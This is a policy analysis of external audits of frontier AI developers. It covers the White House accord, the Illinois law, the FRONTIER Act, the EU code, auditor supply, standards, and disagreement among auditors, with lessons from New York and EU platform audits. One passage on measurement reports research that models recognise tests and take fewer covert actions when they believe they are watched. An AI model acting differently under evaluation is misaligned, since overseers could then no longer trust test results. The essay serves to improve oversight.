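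The accord had no deadlines until officials met the companies on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By December 31, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold its board committee meeting.

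The companies are therefore due to hire auditors at least a month before the deadline for the control standards. An auditor could spend that time learning how the company works, but it could also end up helping to write the standards. Desai warns that a firm that designs controls shouldn't also assess them.

Stan notes that the companies haven't set a date for the auditors to finish. Desai notes that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, such as a year's work by twenty people or a week spent by one consultant reading the company's policies.

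Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" supports OpenAI, but in December the White House said only that companies would "hire an external auditor", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The report names no auditor for any of the six companies.

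If the companies name their auditors, the choices they make by the deadline will still give some evidence about supply. If most of them choose METR, Apollo and a few similar groups, a small number of specialists will have to divide their time among six demanding clients. If they choose large accounting firms, the important detail will be which technical experts those firms bring in. The size of the audit team, the scope of its work and its access to staff would be much better evidence that a real audit is possible than an announcement that a company has hired an auditor.

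### How many auditors Illinois would need

Five companies will almost certainly meet both Illinois thresholds in 2028: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and some large Chinese developers might too, depending on how much computing power they use to train their biggest models. Five to ten developers seems a reasonable estimate for the first year.

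Nobody knows how large the audit teams will be, but Apollo's pilot is a useful guide. It takes six people four months, or 24 person-months, to examine one group of questions at one company. The estimate below assumes that an AAL-1 audit takes less work than the pilot and an AAL-2 audit takes much more. It also assumes that each auditor spends nine months of the year on audits and the rest on training, holidays and finding work.

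| | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed team | 6 people for 2 months | 12 people for 6 months |
| Work per developer | 12 person-months | 72 person-months |
| Work for 5 to 10 developers | 60 to 120 person-months | 360 to 720 person-months |
| Auditors needed if the audits are spread over the year | 7 to 13 | 40 to 80 |
| Auditors needed if every audit happens at once | 30 to 60 | 60 to 120 |

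At AAL-1, the existing specialists could probably handle Illinois's audits with help from a few accounting or security firms, provided the developers didn't all want them in the same two months. At AAL-2, the state could need as many people as the UK institute had on its technical staff in 2025. Most of them would have to leave jobs testing or building models.

The AAL-2 estimate may be too high. If an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes 12 person-months, each person-month costs $25,000 to $50,000. At those rates, $1 million buys only 20 to 40 person-months, so either Brundage and colleagues have a smaller AAL-2 team in mind or the price would be well above their $1 million minimum. At 40 person-months per audit, ten developers would need about 44 auditors over the year, which is still more than three times the AAL-1 figure.

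Auditors have difficulty hiring experts because developers can afford to hire the same people and generally offer them more interesting access. The price of an audit is a smaller obstacle, since even a developer just above the Illinois revenue threshold could easily afford a $1 million audit. AI agents might help, since they can rerun tests and search logs much faster than people can. But an auditor would want to be careful about using Fennick's own model to check Fennick.

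The Illinois law doesn't specify an assurance level. Its audit concerns compliance, so a team might need only two people who understand frontier models and four who are good at checking records. The shortage would then be less severe than it looks from the totals. But the law also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which sounds more like AAL-2. If a developer read the access clause as narrowly as possible and offered only documents, hiring more auditors wouldn't help, because none could see enough to do AAL-2 work.

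### Rules that allow for a shortage

The European Union has tried to account for the shortage of qualified auditors in its rules. Developers can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests.

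The code has two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the code's risk assessment. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

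Suppose Fennick advertises for a biosecurity evaluator for four weeks and nobody suitable applies. Under the code, it can still release the model, but it ought to demand stronger evidence from its own tests or add safeguards, because no outsider has checked its work. This is better than a simple waiver, under which Fennick would gain from failing to find anyone. It is also more workable than the Illinois law, which has no exception for a developer that can't find a competent auditor. The FRONTIER Act delays its adequacy assessments until a licensed body has room for a client.

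The European exception is weak because Fennick decides how much the uncertainty matters. Fennick may also have caused the shortage of evaluators itself. If it offered them three days, no contact with staff and no right to publish, a lack of applicants would show only that the terms were bad. A regulator could check for this by requiring Fennick to submit the advertisement, the terms it offered and every reply. Lawmakers who copied the exception for audits would also have to adapt it, because the code asks outsiders to evaluate models but does not ask them to check whether the developer kept its promises.

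### How a shortage of assessors delayed defence certification

American defence contractors have already faced a version of this problem. In 2020, the US defence department adopted the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was to require almost every company in its supply chain to have an outside assessor certify its security. The rule took effect that November, before any assessment firm was authorised to certify contractors. The first firms were authorised in 2021, and in November of that year the department suspended the scheme and redesigned it.

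The new version lets companies that handle only less sensitive information assess themselves, so well over 100,000 companies no longer need an outside assessment. The department estimated that about 77,000 others would still need an outside certificate. The requirements began to appear in contracts in November 2025, five years after the original rule, and mostly as self-assessments. The department scheduled wider use of outside certification for November 2026.

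There were roughly 80 authorised assessment firms in autumn 2025, or one for every 960 companies that would need a certificate. If each firm completed one assessment a week, assessing every company once would take about 19 years, and a certificate lasts only three years. The department planned to phase in the requirement, which gives firms time to expand, but they would still need much more capacity.

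Illinois has perhaps ten developers to audit instead of 77,000, so a single good team could make a noticeable difference. But defence assessors work through a fixed list of 110 security requirements, which a firm can train new staff to apply. Frontier auditors have no such list, and a new recruit can't learn from a manual how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

The defence department's phased approach would suit AI audits better than its original deadline would. Illinois could accept a fairly basic compliance audit in 2028, require interviews and access to systems a year or two later, and expect AAL-2 work only from the largest developers, once several audit teams had shown they could do it. The state's emergency management agency could recommend this schedule in its first annual report, due in January 2029. By then it should know which auditors the developers hired and what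 those auditors could see.

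## Whether there are standards to audit against

BSA treats three kinds of standard as one when it objects that an audit means nothing without a standard. Suppose an auditor is checking whether Fennick, the invented developer, kept its promise to test every model for bioweapons assistance before release. A standard for conduct would set how dangerous a model may be before Fennick must withhold it. A standard for measurement would ensure that a score of 62 percent means the same at Fennick as at a rival. A standard for auditing would set how much evidence the auditor must gather before signing.

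Auditing standards are the most mature, because accountants and certifiers had already written general ones for other work. Conduct standards cover how a company organises itself but not how much catastrophic risk it may take. Measurement standards are mostly voluntary guidance, and the most developed guidance covers the easiest kinds of test.

### Standards for doing the audit

Accountants often examine things other than accounts, such as a company's carbon emissions or security controls. Many follow ISAE 3000 (Revised), an international standard from 2013. *AI assessments*, a policy paper from ACCA, an accountants' association, and EY, an accounting firm, explains how the standard could apply to AI. The auditor must have no conflicts of interest, understand the subject, gather enough evidence and state a conclusion. The auditor must also choose between "reasonable" and "limited" assurance.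 With reasonable assurance, the auditor would state that Fennick complied. With limited assurance, which takes less evidence, the auditor would state only that it noticed nothing to suggest Fennick had failed to comply.

German public auditors have had a more specific standard, IDW PS 861, since 2023. It covers voluntary audits of AI systems and includes criteria on ethics, law, traceability, security and performance.

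ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that certify companies against that standard (ISO, 2025), and accreditation bodies can use it to judge the certifiers. The trade groups' complaint that nobody has agreed how to audit AI is therefore wrong about this kind of certificate, though it is closer to the truth for frontier developers. These standards don't cover how to confirm that Fennick's list of models is complete, or when to rerun a bioweapons test.

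The Illinois law requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use that phrase for their rules on auditing financial statements, which would help little here. An accounting firm would probably use the profession's separate standards for examining other claims, including whether a company complied with a law. A specialist group such as METR may never have worked under either set of standards. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, avoids the confusion by referring to "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" instead of "standards", but that wording gives a court even less guidance.

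### Standards for the developer's conduct

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set up, run and keep improving a management system for AI. Fennick could earn a certificate by giving named people responsibility for risk, following its procedures and correcting problems. The standard doesn't limit how much a model may help with a bioweapon, so a well-organised company with a reckless limit could still be certified.

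The European Union wants more detailed standards for its AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each standard and, if it matches the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act.

The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were due to finish these standards by August 2025, according to a newsletter by Adam Leon Smith. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first one, EN 18286 on quality management, in July, almost a year late. The standard became applicable on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

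EN 18286 is for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An auditor could use its questions about responsibilities and records, but couldn't use the standard to determine whether Fennick's limit on bioweapons assistance is safe.

### Auditing developers against their own promises

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act avoid this problem by basing compliance audits on the developer's own framework. Illinois adds a few duties listed in the law, but each company still writes many of the criteria for its own audit.

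Suppose Fennick promises to ask every model 300 questions about dangerous pathogens before release. If a model answers more than 60 percent correctly, Fennick will withhold it until its safety filters block at least 99 percent of dangerous requests in a separate test. An invented rival, Marlow, promises "appropriate" testing and "proportionate" safeguards. Both companies run the same tests. Each model scores 62 percent, each model's filters block 97 percent of dangerous requests, and both companies release their models anyway.

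| What the auditor asks | Fennick | Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company do the testing it promised? | Yes, all 300 questions | Yes, if 300 questions are "appropriate", though 30 might have been too |
| Did the score call for stronger filters? | Yes, because 62 percent is above the limit | The framework has no limit |
| Were the filters good enough? | No, because 97 percent is below 99 percent | Probably, because Marlow's managers judged them proportionate |
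| What does the report conclude? | Fennick broke its framework | Marlow substantially complied |

The two models are equally dangerous, but only Fennick has to publish a failure and risk a fine. Its lawyers would probably suggest replacing the numbers in its framework with "appropriate". The law would allow this, because the Illinois General Assembly text lets a developer make a material change to its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Schwab similarly argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that New York's law rewards frameworks that are easy to comply with over ones that reduce risk.

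ACCA and EY write that good criteria are relevant, objective, measurable and complete, and that vague criteria can make it difficult to give any assurance. A strict auditor could therefore refuse to audit the word "appropriate" until Marlow defined it. But Marlow could look for a less demanding auditor, and the Illinois law has no special procedure for a promise too vague to audit.

The auditor could also report what Marlow did and let readers judge it. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compares this with auditing a company whose debts exceed its assets, where the audit is still successful if it establishes the facts. Marlow's auditor could report the 300 questions, the 62 percent score and the 97 percent block rate without deciding whether they were acceptable. This answers BSA well, because readers would learn something important even though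 nobody has agreed on a limit. However, the Illinois law requires the auditor to describe material deviations but doesn't expressly require a description of the conduct that counted as compliance, so Marlow's report might leave those numbers out. Legislators could fix this by requiring auditors to describe how the company carried out each promise.

Minimum content rules would make it harder for Marlow to write a vague framework. The officials who write the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could make every framework name its tests, the score that triggers action and the action that follows. Illinois has a weaker rule, which requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds". An auditor could object if Marlow's framework left out thresholds, but a sentence saying that its experts choose one for each model might satisfy the rule.

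Content rules alone wouldn't stop Marlow from choosing a limit of 95 percent. An adequacy assessment could, but the FRONTIER Act requires one only for very large developers. A smaller company could therefore keep its lenient limit unless officials set a stricter minimum.

Schwab would require adequacy assessments by law and have officials write the criteria afterwards. She also wants outsiders to repeat developers' capability tests and try to defeat their safeguards. Under this plan, early assessors would rely heavily on their own judgement, and some would judge badly. But Marlow would at least have to defend its 95 percent limit to someone outside the company, which a compliance audit would not require.

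### Why test scores are hard to standardise

Even Fennick's precise promise depends on a measurement that testers can make in different ways. NIST, the American standards agency, acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". It was seeking comments until March 31, 2026, on AI 800-2, a draft guide by its AI testing centre, CAISI. A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of test scores, according to NIST's *New Report*.

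ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method that NIST released in August for organisations that want to design their own evaluations instead of using a one-size-fits-all test. A custom test may suit Fennick's model better, but it makes Fennick's score harder to compare with Marlow's.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the guidance most relevant to outside evaluators. Nine national governments, including those of the United States and Britain, developed it with the European Union. It covers existing tests that software can grade automatically, but not attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or studies of whether a model helps people carry out a task. Fennick's 300 questions are therefore within its scope. A frontier auditor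 would want to know about the test of Fennick's filters and about an experiment on whether novices do better laboratory work with the model's help, but the guidance covers neither.

The score also depends on how hard testers work to draw out the model's abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. Suppose Fennick's model refuses 75 of the 300 questions and answers 144 of the other 225 correctly. Its score is 48 percent, well below the limit. Another tester rewords the questions so that the model stops refusing. At the same accuracy, it now answers 192 of the 300 correctly and scores 64 percent. The model hasn't changed, but Fennick may no longer release it without stronger filters.

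The International Network warns that poor elicitation can cause testers to underestimate what a model can do, and that testers can also tune their methods too closely to one test. It recommends grading all models the same way but allowing different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Testers should record every change they make and how it affected the results. An auditor could use those records to check whether Fennick stopped trying as soon as it had a score it liked.

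The score also depends on chance. If the 300 questions are a random sample of those an attacker might ask, a score of 58 percent is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 52 to 64 percent. Fennick would pass under its own rule, even though the model's true rate might well be over the 60 percent limit. A better rule would require the whole range to fall below 60 percent, or require more questions.

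Another difficulty is that models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated. Transluce found in August 2026 that models respond more cautiously to people who appear to work at AI laboratories, which suggests the problem persists. A standard test could make this worse, because a model that has seen its format many times may recognise it more easily.

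Standard questions can also leak into training data. NIST started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Secrecy protects the test but makes it harder for readers to see what a model passed. Testers could publish the topics, grading rules and old questions, as school examiners do, while keeping the current questions secret.

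Finally, a finding can go out of date as soon as the model or its tools change. Suppose Fennick's model scores 55 percent in March, and in May Fennick connects it to a library of scientific papers. It might then score 70 percent without being retrained. The FRONTIER Act treats a new feature as a "substantial modification" only when it is significant enough to require a new risk assessment, and leaves officials to decide when that is. An audit report should therefore identify the version and tools that Fennick tested, and list the changes that would invalidate the result.

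### A prototype from Carnegie Mellon

Researchers have begun to design more detailed methods for auditing AI. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, a January 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a prototype with four parts. A responsibility chart shows who should be involved at each stage, from deciding whether to build a system to monitoring it in use. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each of them. The assessor uses a grading table to rate both the process and its results as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. A report template combines these ratings into one of four overall grades, the lowest of which means the assessor didn't get enough access to judge.

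That lowest grade would be useful in frontier audits. If Fennick refused to let its auditor speak to engineers, the auditor could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion, and readers wouldn't mistake the lack of findings for a clean result.

The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents that a private company had already abandoned. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the tool largely to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The other system, still in testing, was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Seven people took part, and one user complained of having no way to find out how the tool affected people. In both cases, staff had left and taken knowledge with them, and a test log would have revealed very little of what the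 researchers learned.

The trials are weak evidence that the method works in general, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they barely tested the half of the grading table that concerns results. They also used the interviews about the document tool to help design the table, so only the housing tool was a fresh test of it. They applied the method themselves, so the trials can't show whether an outside firm would give the same grades.

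Six experienced practitioners also reviewed the prototype. Most considered it sound, but three thought errors could arise from assessors' skills, inconsistent judgements or unclear information needs. The table's wording supports their concern. In one row, a "basic" process has "room for improvement" and an "intermediate" one has "some room for improvement". One practitioner found the method less applicable to general-purpose AI, which is what frontier developers build. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment. PwC, an accounting firm that could sell such assessments, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the research.

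The prototype is probably most useful to a frontier auditor as a source of interview questions. The auditor would still need ways to check a model's abilities, its safeguards and the company's list of models.

### Fixed standards or a standing board

Kim and colleagues want someone to keep their method up to date. Manheim and colleagues go further and argue that writing fixed standards is harmful. They write that AI changes too quickly, and that an audit standard suited to ChatGPT in 2022 would have been useless by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had changed the underlying model and added images. Competing organisations also produce inconsistent standards that few people follow. Companies treat a numerical limit as a target and stay just under it, and published tests end up in training data.

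One proposal is a permanent audit standards board that involves regulators, industry, auditors and the public. The board would combine broad principles with minimum rules and issue guidance when new questions came up. It would also have auditors examine how a company develops its models and whether employees feel able to raise safety concerns.

This argument is persuasive about measurement. Fennick's limit of 60 percent on 300 fixed questions could have every problem on their list. A board could replace leaked questions, require stronger elicitation, and lower the limit when new tools made the same knowledge more dangerous.

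The case against fixed standards is much less persuasive for auditing. ISAE 3000 is more than a decade old and still applies to AI, because its rules on conflicts of interest and evidence don't depend on the technology. Auditors will still need to compare test dates with release dates when today's models are obsolete. Fixed standards for that work would do far more good than harm.

A permanent board can be slow, too. Manheim and colleagues offer the Financial Accounting Standards Board as a model, but it didn't issue a standard on accounting for crypto assets until December 2023, almost fifteen years after bitcoin appeared. That board writes rules for companies' accounts, while other bodies write the rules for auditors, so an AI board would have to do both jobs.

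CEN and CENELEC are also permanent bodies, and their AI standards were still late. To speed up the work, they decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, and to save any comments for the next edition, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). An AI board would need similar powers to publish standards before everyone agreed.

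If the board worked quickly, its membership would matter more. Frontier developers employ many of the people who understand these tests best, but those companies would benefit from lenient tests. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board alone wouldn't prevent industry capture. Limiting developers' seats and publishing members' objections would help.

The FRONTIER Act would instead have a government official update the requirements for frameworks. The official must review them yearly, but usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before changing them, which can take many months. That is fast enough for a rule that every framework must name a test, a limit and a consequence, but too slow for replacing leaked test questions. Congress could keep the lasting duties in regulations and let a small technical board update the tests and immediately withdraw any that are compromised.

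## Conflicting findings and overlapping audit rules

Two auditors may apply the same rule to the same company and reach opposite conclusions, which leaves readers unsure whom to believe. Several governments may also each require an audit, so a company pays several teams to ask its engineers similar questions. These problems need different remedies. A shared rulebook would make auditors more consistent, but it wouldn't reduce the number of audits. A single national law might reduce that number without making auditors more consistent.

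### How two competent auditors can disagree

Suppose Fennick, the invented developer, promises that its filters will block at least 95 percent of dangerous biology requests. Two auditors each send its newest model 1,000 such requests, some stated plainly and others disguised, for example as a scene in a novel. The filters block 99 percent of the plain requests and 85 percent of the disguised ones.

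| | Auditor A | Auditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 800, of which the filters block 792 | 200, of which the filters block 198 |
| Disguised requests | 200, of which the filters block 170 | 800, of which the filters block 680 |
| Total blocked | 96.2 percent | 87.8 percent |
| Conclusion | Fennick kept its promise | Fennick broke its promise |

Neither auditor made a mistake, and the gap between their results is much too large to be chance. Fennick passes whenever disguised requests make up less than about 29 percent of the test, and its promise doesn't specify that share. Auditor A could argue that most people ask plainly, while Auditor B could argue that someone planning an attack would try a disguise, which seems more relevant to catastrophic risk. If both had published separate rates for plain and disguised requests, readers would have seen that the auditors agree about the model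 and disagree only about which requests matter.

The mix of requests is a difference in method, but auditors can disagree for other reasons:

- **Scope:** One auditor examines the chatbot Fennick sells, and the other also examines the version its own engineers use, which has weaker filters.
- **Criteria:** The model refuses to give instructions but names a helpful textbook. One auditor counts that as a block and the other doesn't.
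- **Threshold:** Fennick tested ten of its eleven models on time. One auditor thinks it "substantially complied", and the other thinks a single untested release is too many. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both use that phrase, and the federal bill doesn't define it.
- **Access:** One auditor reads documents. The other also interviews an engineer, who mentions that the filters switch off when the system is busy.

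Clearer rules could settle most, but not all, of these disagreements. CDT points out that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which AI risks matter most and how they might arise. When two auditors differ for these reasons, a rule that forced them to agree would only hide the uncertainty from readers.

### How few New York employers posted an audit

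New York City has required audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test those tools for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The law shows what happens when a government requires AI audits before an auditing profession exists, although bias in hiring is a very different subject from catastrophic risk.

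Hardly any employers seem to have published an audit report. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives a narrower count from the same project, in which 14 of 267 employers with open jobs in New York City had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice. The share with a report was about 5 percent on either count, so including employers that weren't hiring in the city explains very little of the shortfall.

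The 95 percent of employers without a public audit may not all have broken the law. An employer doesn't need an audit if it uses no automated tool or if its tool plays only a small part in its decisions. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool counts, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to establish an effective audit regime, partly because it left key terms unclear.

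In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law during the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city agency's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance checks.

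AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 cases of potential non-compliance. Some of those cases may turn out to be lawful. The comparison is still unusually good evidence of how much reviewers' findings can differ, because both offices applied the same law to the same companies.

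The difference may have come more from effort than from judgement. A newsletter from the Comptroller's office, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, explains that the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to improve. DCI performs the audits that employers post, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

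Illinois should be able to spot a missing audit much more easily, since an official could check the websites of five to ten developers in a morning. Judging whether the audits are any good will be harder, and New York's experience with auditors' methods is more worrying on that point.

### How New York's auditors varied

Under the city's Local Law 144, the auditor calculates the share of each racial or sex group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest group's share. The result is the impact ratio. Federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a tool may disadvantage a group. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't require them to reach 0.8.

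In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 by 11 auditors. Of these audits, 54 percent contained at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the law requires.

The main reason was that auditors disagreed about which groups could set the highest rate. The law lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of white applicants, 42 percent of Black applicants, and 60 percent of a group that makes up 1 percent of the data. An auditor who excludes the small group divides 42 by 50 and reports 0.84 for Black applicants, above the four-fifths line, while an auditor who includes it divides 42 by 60 and reports 0.70, well below the line.

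The data also varied, with three quarters of the reports using records of real applicants and 16 percent using test data. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the source for the rest. Some auditors had generated fake scores with a random number function. Such scores are the same on average for every group, so they can't be used to test how the tool treats real people.

Even the audits of real applicants had large gaps, because 83 percent of all the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. For example, suppose a tool selects 50 percent of white applicants and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't give their race. If all 50 were Black, the true ratio would be 0.6 if the tool rejected them all and about 1.27 if it selected them all.

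Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published ratios and found that the true value could be below 0.8 for 70 percent of them. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 percent, which still leaves many results that an auditor can't be confident about.

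The same tools can look safe or unsafe depending on how auditors summarise the results. *Null Compliance* found that 96 percent of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger collection, found that 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The second figure sounds worse, but the two are compatible because the earlier collection had about 30 ratios per report. If each ratio had an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about 71 percent of reports would contain at least one that did.

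An auditor therefore has wide discretion to declare that a tool "passed". One audit firm passed tools even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool.

Auditors of frontier models have a much vaguer task than auditors who only divide one percentage by another, so they will probably disagree more. Critics will at least be able to read every report, since there will be few of them.

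### The European platform audits

Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) contrasts these audits with the AI Act, which relies more on companies assessing themselves.

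In the first round of published reports, EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. These firms checked compliance with many of the same duties, some of which are fairly concrete. For instance, a platform must keep each advertisement in a public archive until a year after it last appeared. An auditor can check this with a sample of old advertisements, and different firms should usually get the same answer.

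Other duties leave more to judgement. Platforms must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" way and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks. Under the EU's rules for these audits, the platform tells the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. If one platform defines "timely" as a day and another as a week, both could get a positive conclusion. The auditor can criticise a benchmark in its comments, but a reader who only counts positive conclusions would miss that.

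Readers can't tell from the published conclusions which firm is strictest, because each firm audited a different company. If KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion on a duty where EY gave YouTube a positive one, TikTok might have behaved worse or KPMG might have applied a stricter standard. Comparing a platform's audits before and after it switches firms doesn't resolve this, because the platform's conduct may also have changed.

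The overall opinions are even less helpful because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that fails one duty therefore gets the same overall result as one that fails fifteen.

The European Commission could learn more by giving several firms the same evidence file and comparing their conclusions. When it finds that a platform has breached a duty, it could also compare its decision with what the platform's auditor had concluded about that duty. One such decision came in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for breaches that included faults in its advertising archive. If an auditor's positive conclusions repeatedly turned out to be wrong, platforms and regulators would have good reason to stop trusting that auditor. Illinois could run similar checks on its first few audits at little cost.

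### How many audits one developer could owe

Suppose Fennick is now a very large developer that sells models in the United States and Europe. It has signed the EU's code of practice and the White House accord, and this year it releases two models that need an outside evaluation under the code. The table shows what it would have to do if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and left the Illinois law in place.

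| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the outsider examines | Least work in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Compliance with Section 10, including the framework | 1 audit |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 4(c) | Proposed | Compliance with the framework | 1 audit |
| FRONTIER Act, Section 5 | Proposed | Adequacy of the framework and safeguards | 2 reports |
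| EU code of practice | Pledge by companies that sign it | What the most capable models can do | 2 evaluations, one per model |
| White House accord | Pledge | Whether internal controls work | 1 audit, if Fennick repeats it yearly |

The law requires only one of the seven pieces of outside work, the Illinois audit. Three of the others are pledges and three are proposals. The EU code has more force than an ordinary pledge, because a company that doesn't sign it must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The accord is weaker. The deadlines Stan lists don't include how often a company must repeat its audit, so Fennick might do it once and stop.

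This count could also include the same pledge twice under different names. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the same accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The pledges may not stay voluntary. The accord suggests that turning its steps into law over time may make sense, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If Congress did this without changing the other rules, Fennick would face another compulsory audit of much the same controls.

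### Which work the audits could share

| Work | Illinois | FRONTIER 4(c) | FRONTIER 5 | EU code | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the list of models and test dates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Interview staff about internal controls | Probably | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Run tests on the models | No | No | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| Check transparency reports | Yes | No | No | No | No |
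| Judge whether safeguards are good enough | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |

The largest overlap is inside the FRONTIER Act. The IVO judges adequacy, but Fennick's summary of each IVO report must also include the IVO's determination of whether Fennick followed its framework. The compliance auditor makes the same determination every year, so Fennick would pay for three of these determinations a year in total.

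Congress could let the IVO rely on the compliance audit for this part, or let one firm do both jobs. The U.S. House bill doesn't seem to rule out using one firm, but the conflict-of-interest rules, which officials haven't written yet, might.

Sharing evidence could save a lot of work. Four of the rules lead to five yearly examinations of how Fennick runs its business: the Illinois audit, the federal compliance audit, two IVO reports and the accord audit. If each takes 12 person-months, as in the earlier estimate for a basic audit, and seven of those are spent collecting evidence, five separate teams would need 60 person-months. They would need 34 if they collected the evidence once, spent two more person-months updating it mid-year, and each spent the remaining five reaching its own conclusions. The proportions are guesses, but a saving of this size would matter when so few people are qualified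 to do the work.

There are two practical obstacles. The audits may cover different periods, though Fennick could solve that by choosing the same start date for each. Confidentiality is harder to solve, because Illinois and Section 4(c) both let Fennick forbid note-taking, and an auditor with no notes has little to pass on to the next team. The teams would have to work from Fennick's own evidence file instead. That would be fairly safe if the file were complete and tamper-evident, but a file that Fennick had edited would mislead every team.

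### A common report format

The easiest remedy is a common report format. Every report could list the exact model versions, the period covered, the tests, the number and type of requests in each test, the evidence the auditor asked for and didn't get, and the threshold for a material failure. Readers would immediately see that the two auditors in the example used different mixes of plain and disguised requests.

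Gerchick and colleagues recommend something similar after spending hundreds of hours finding and deciphering New York's audits. They want reports that software can read, with a version number for each tool and the dates of the data. They also want a public archive, because some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which could let a company remove a bad result unnoticed.

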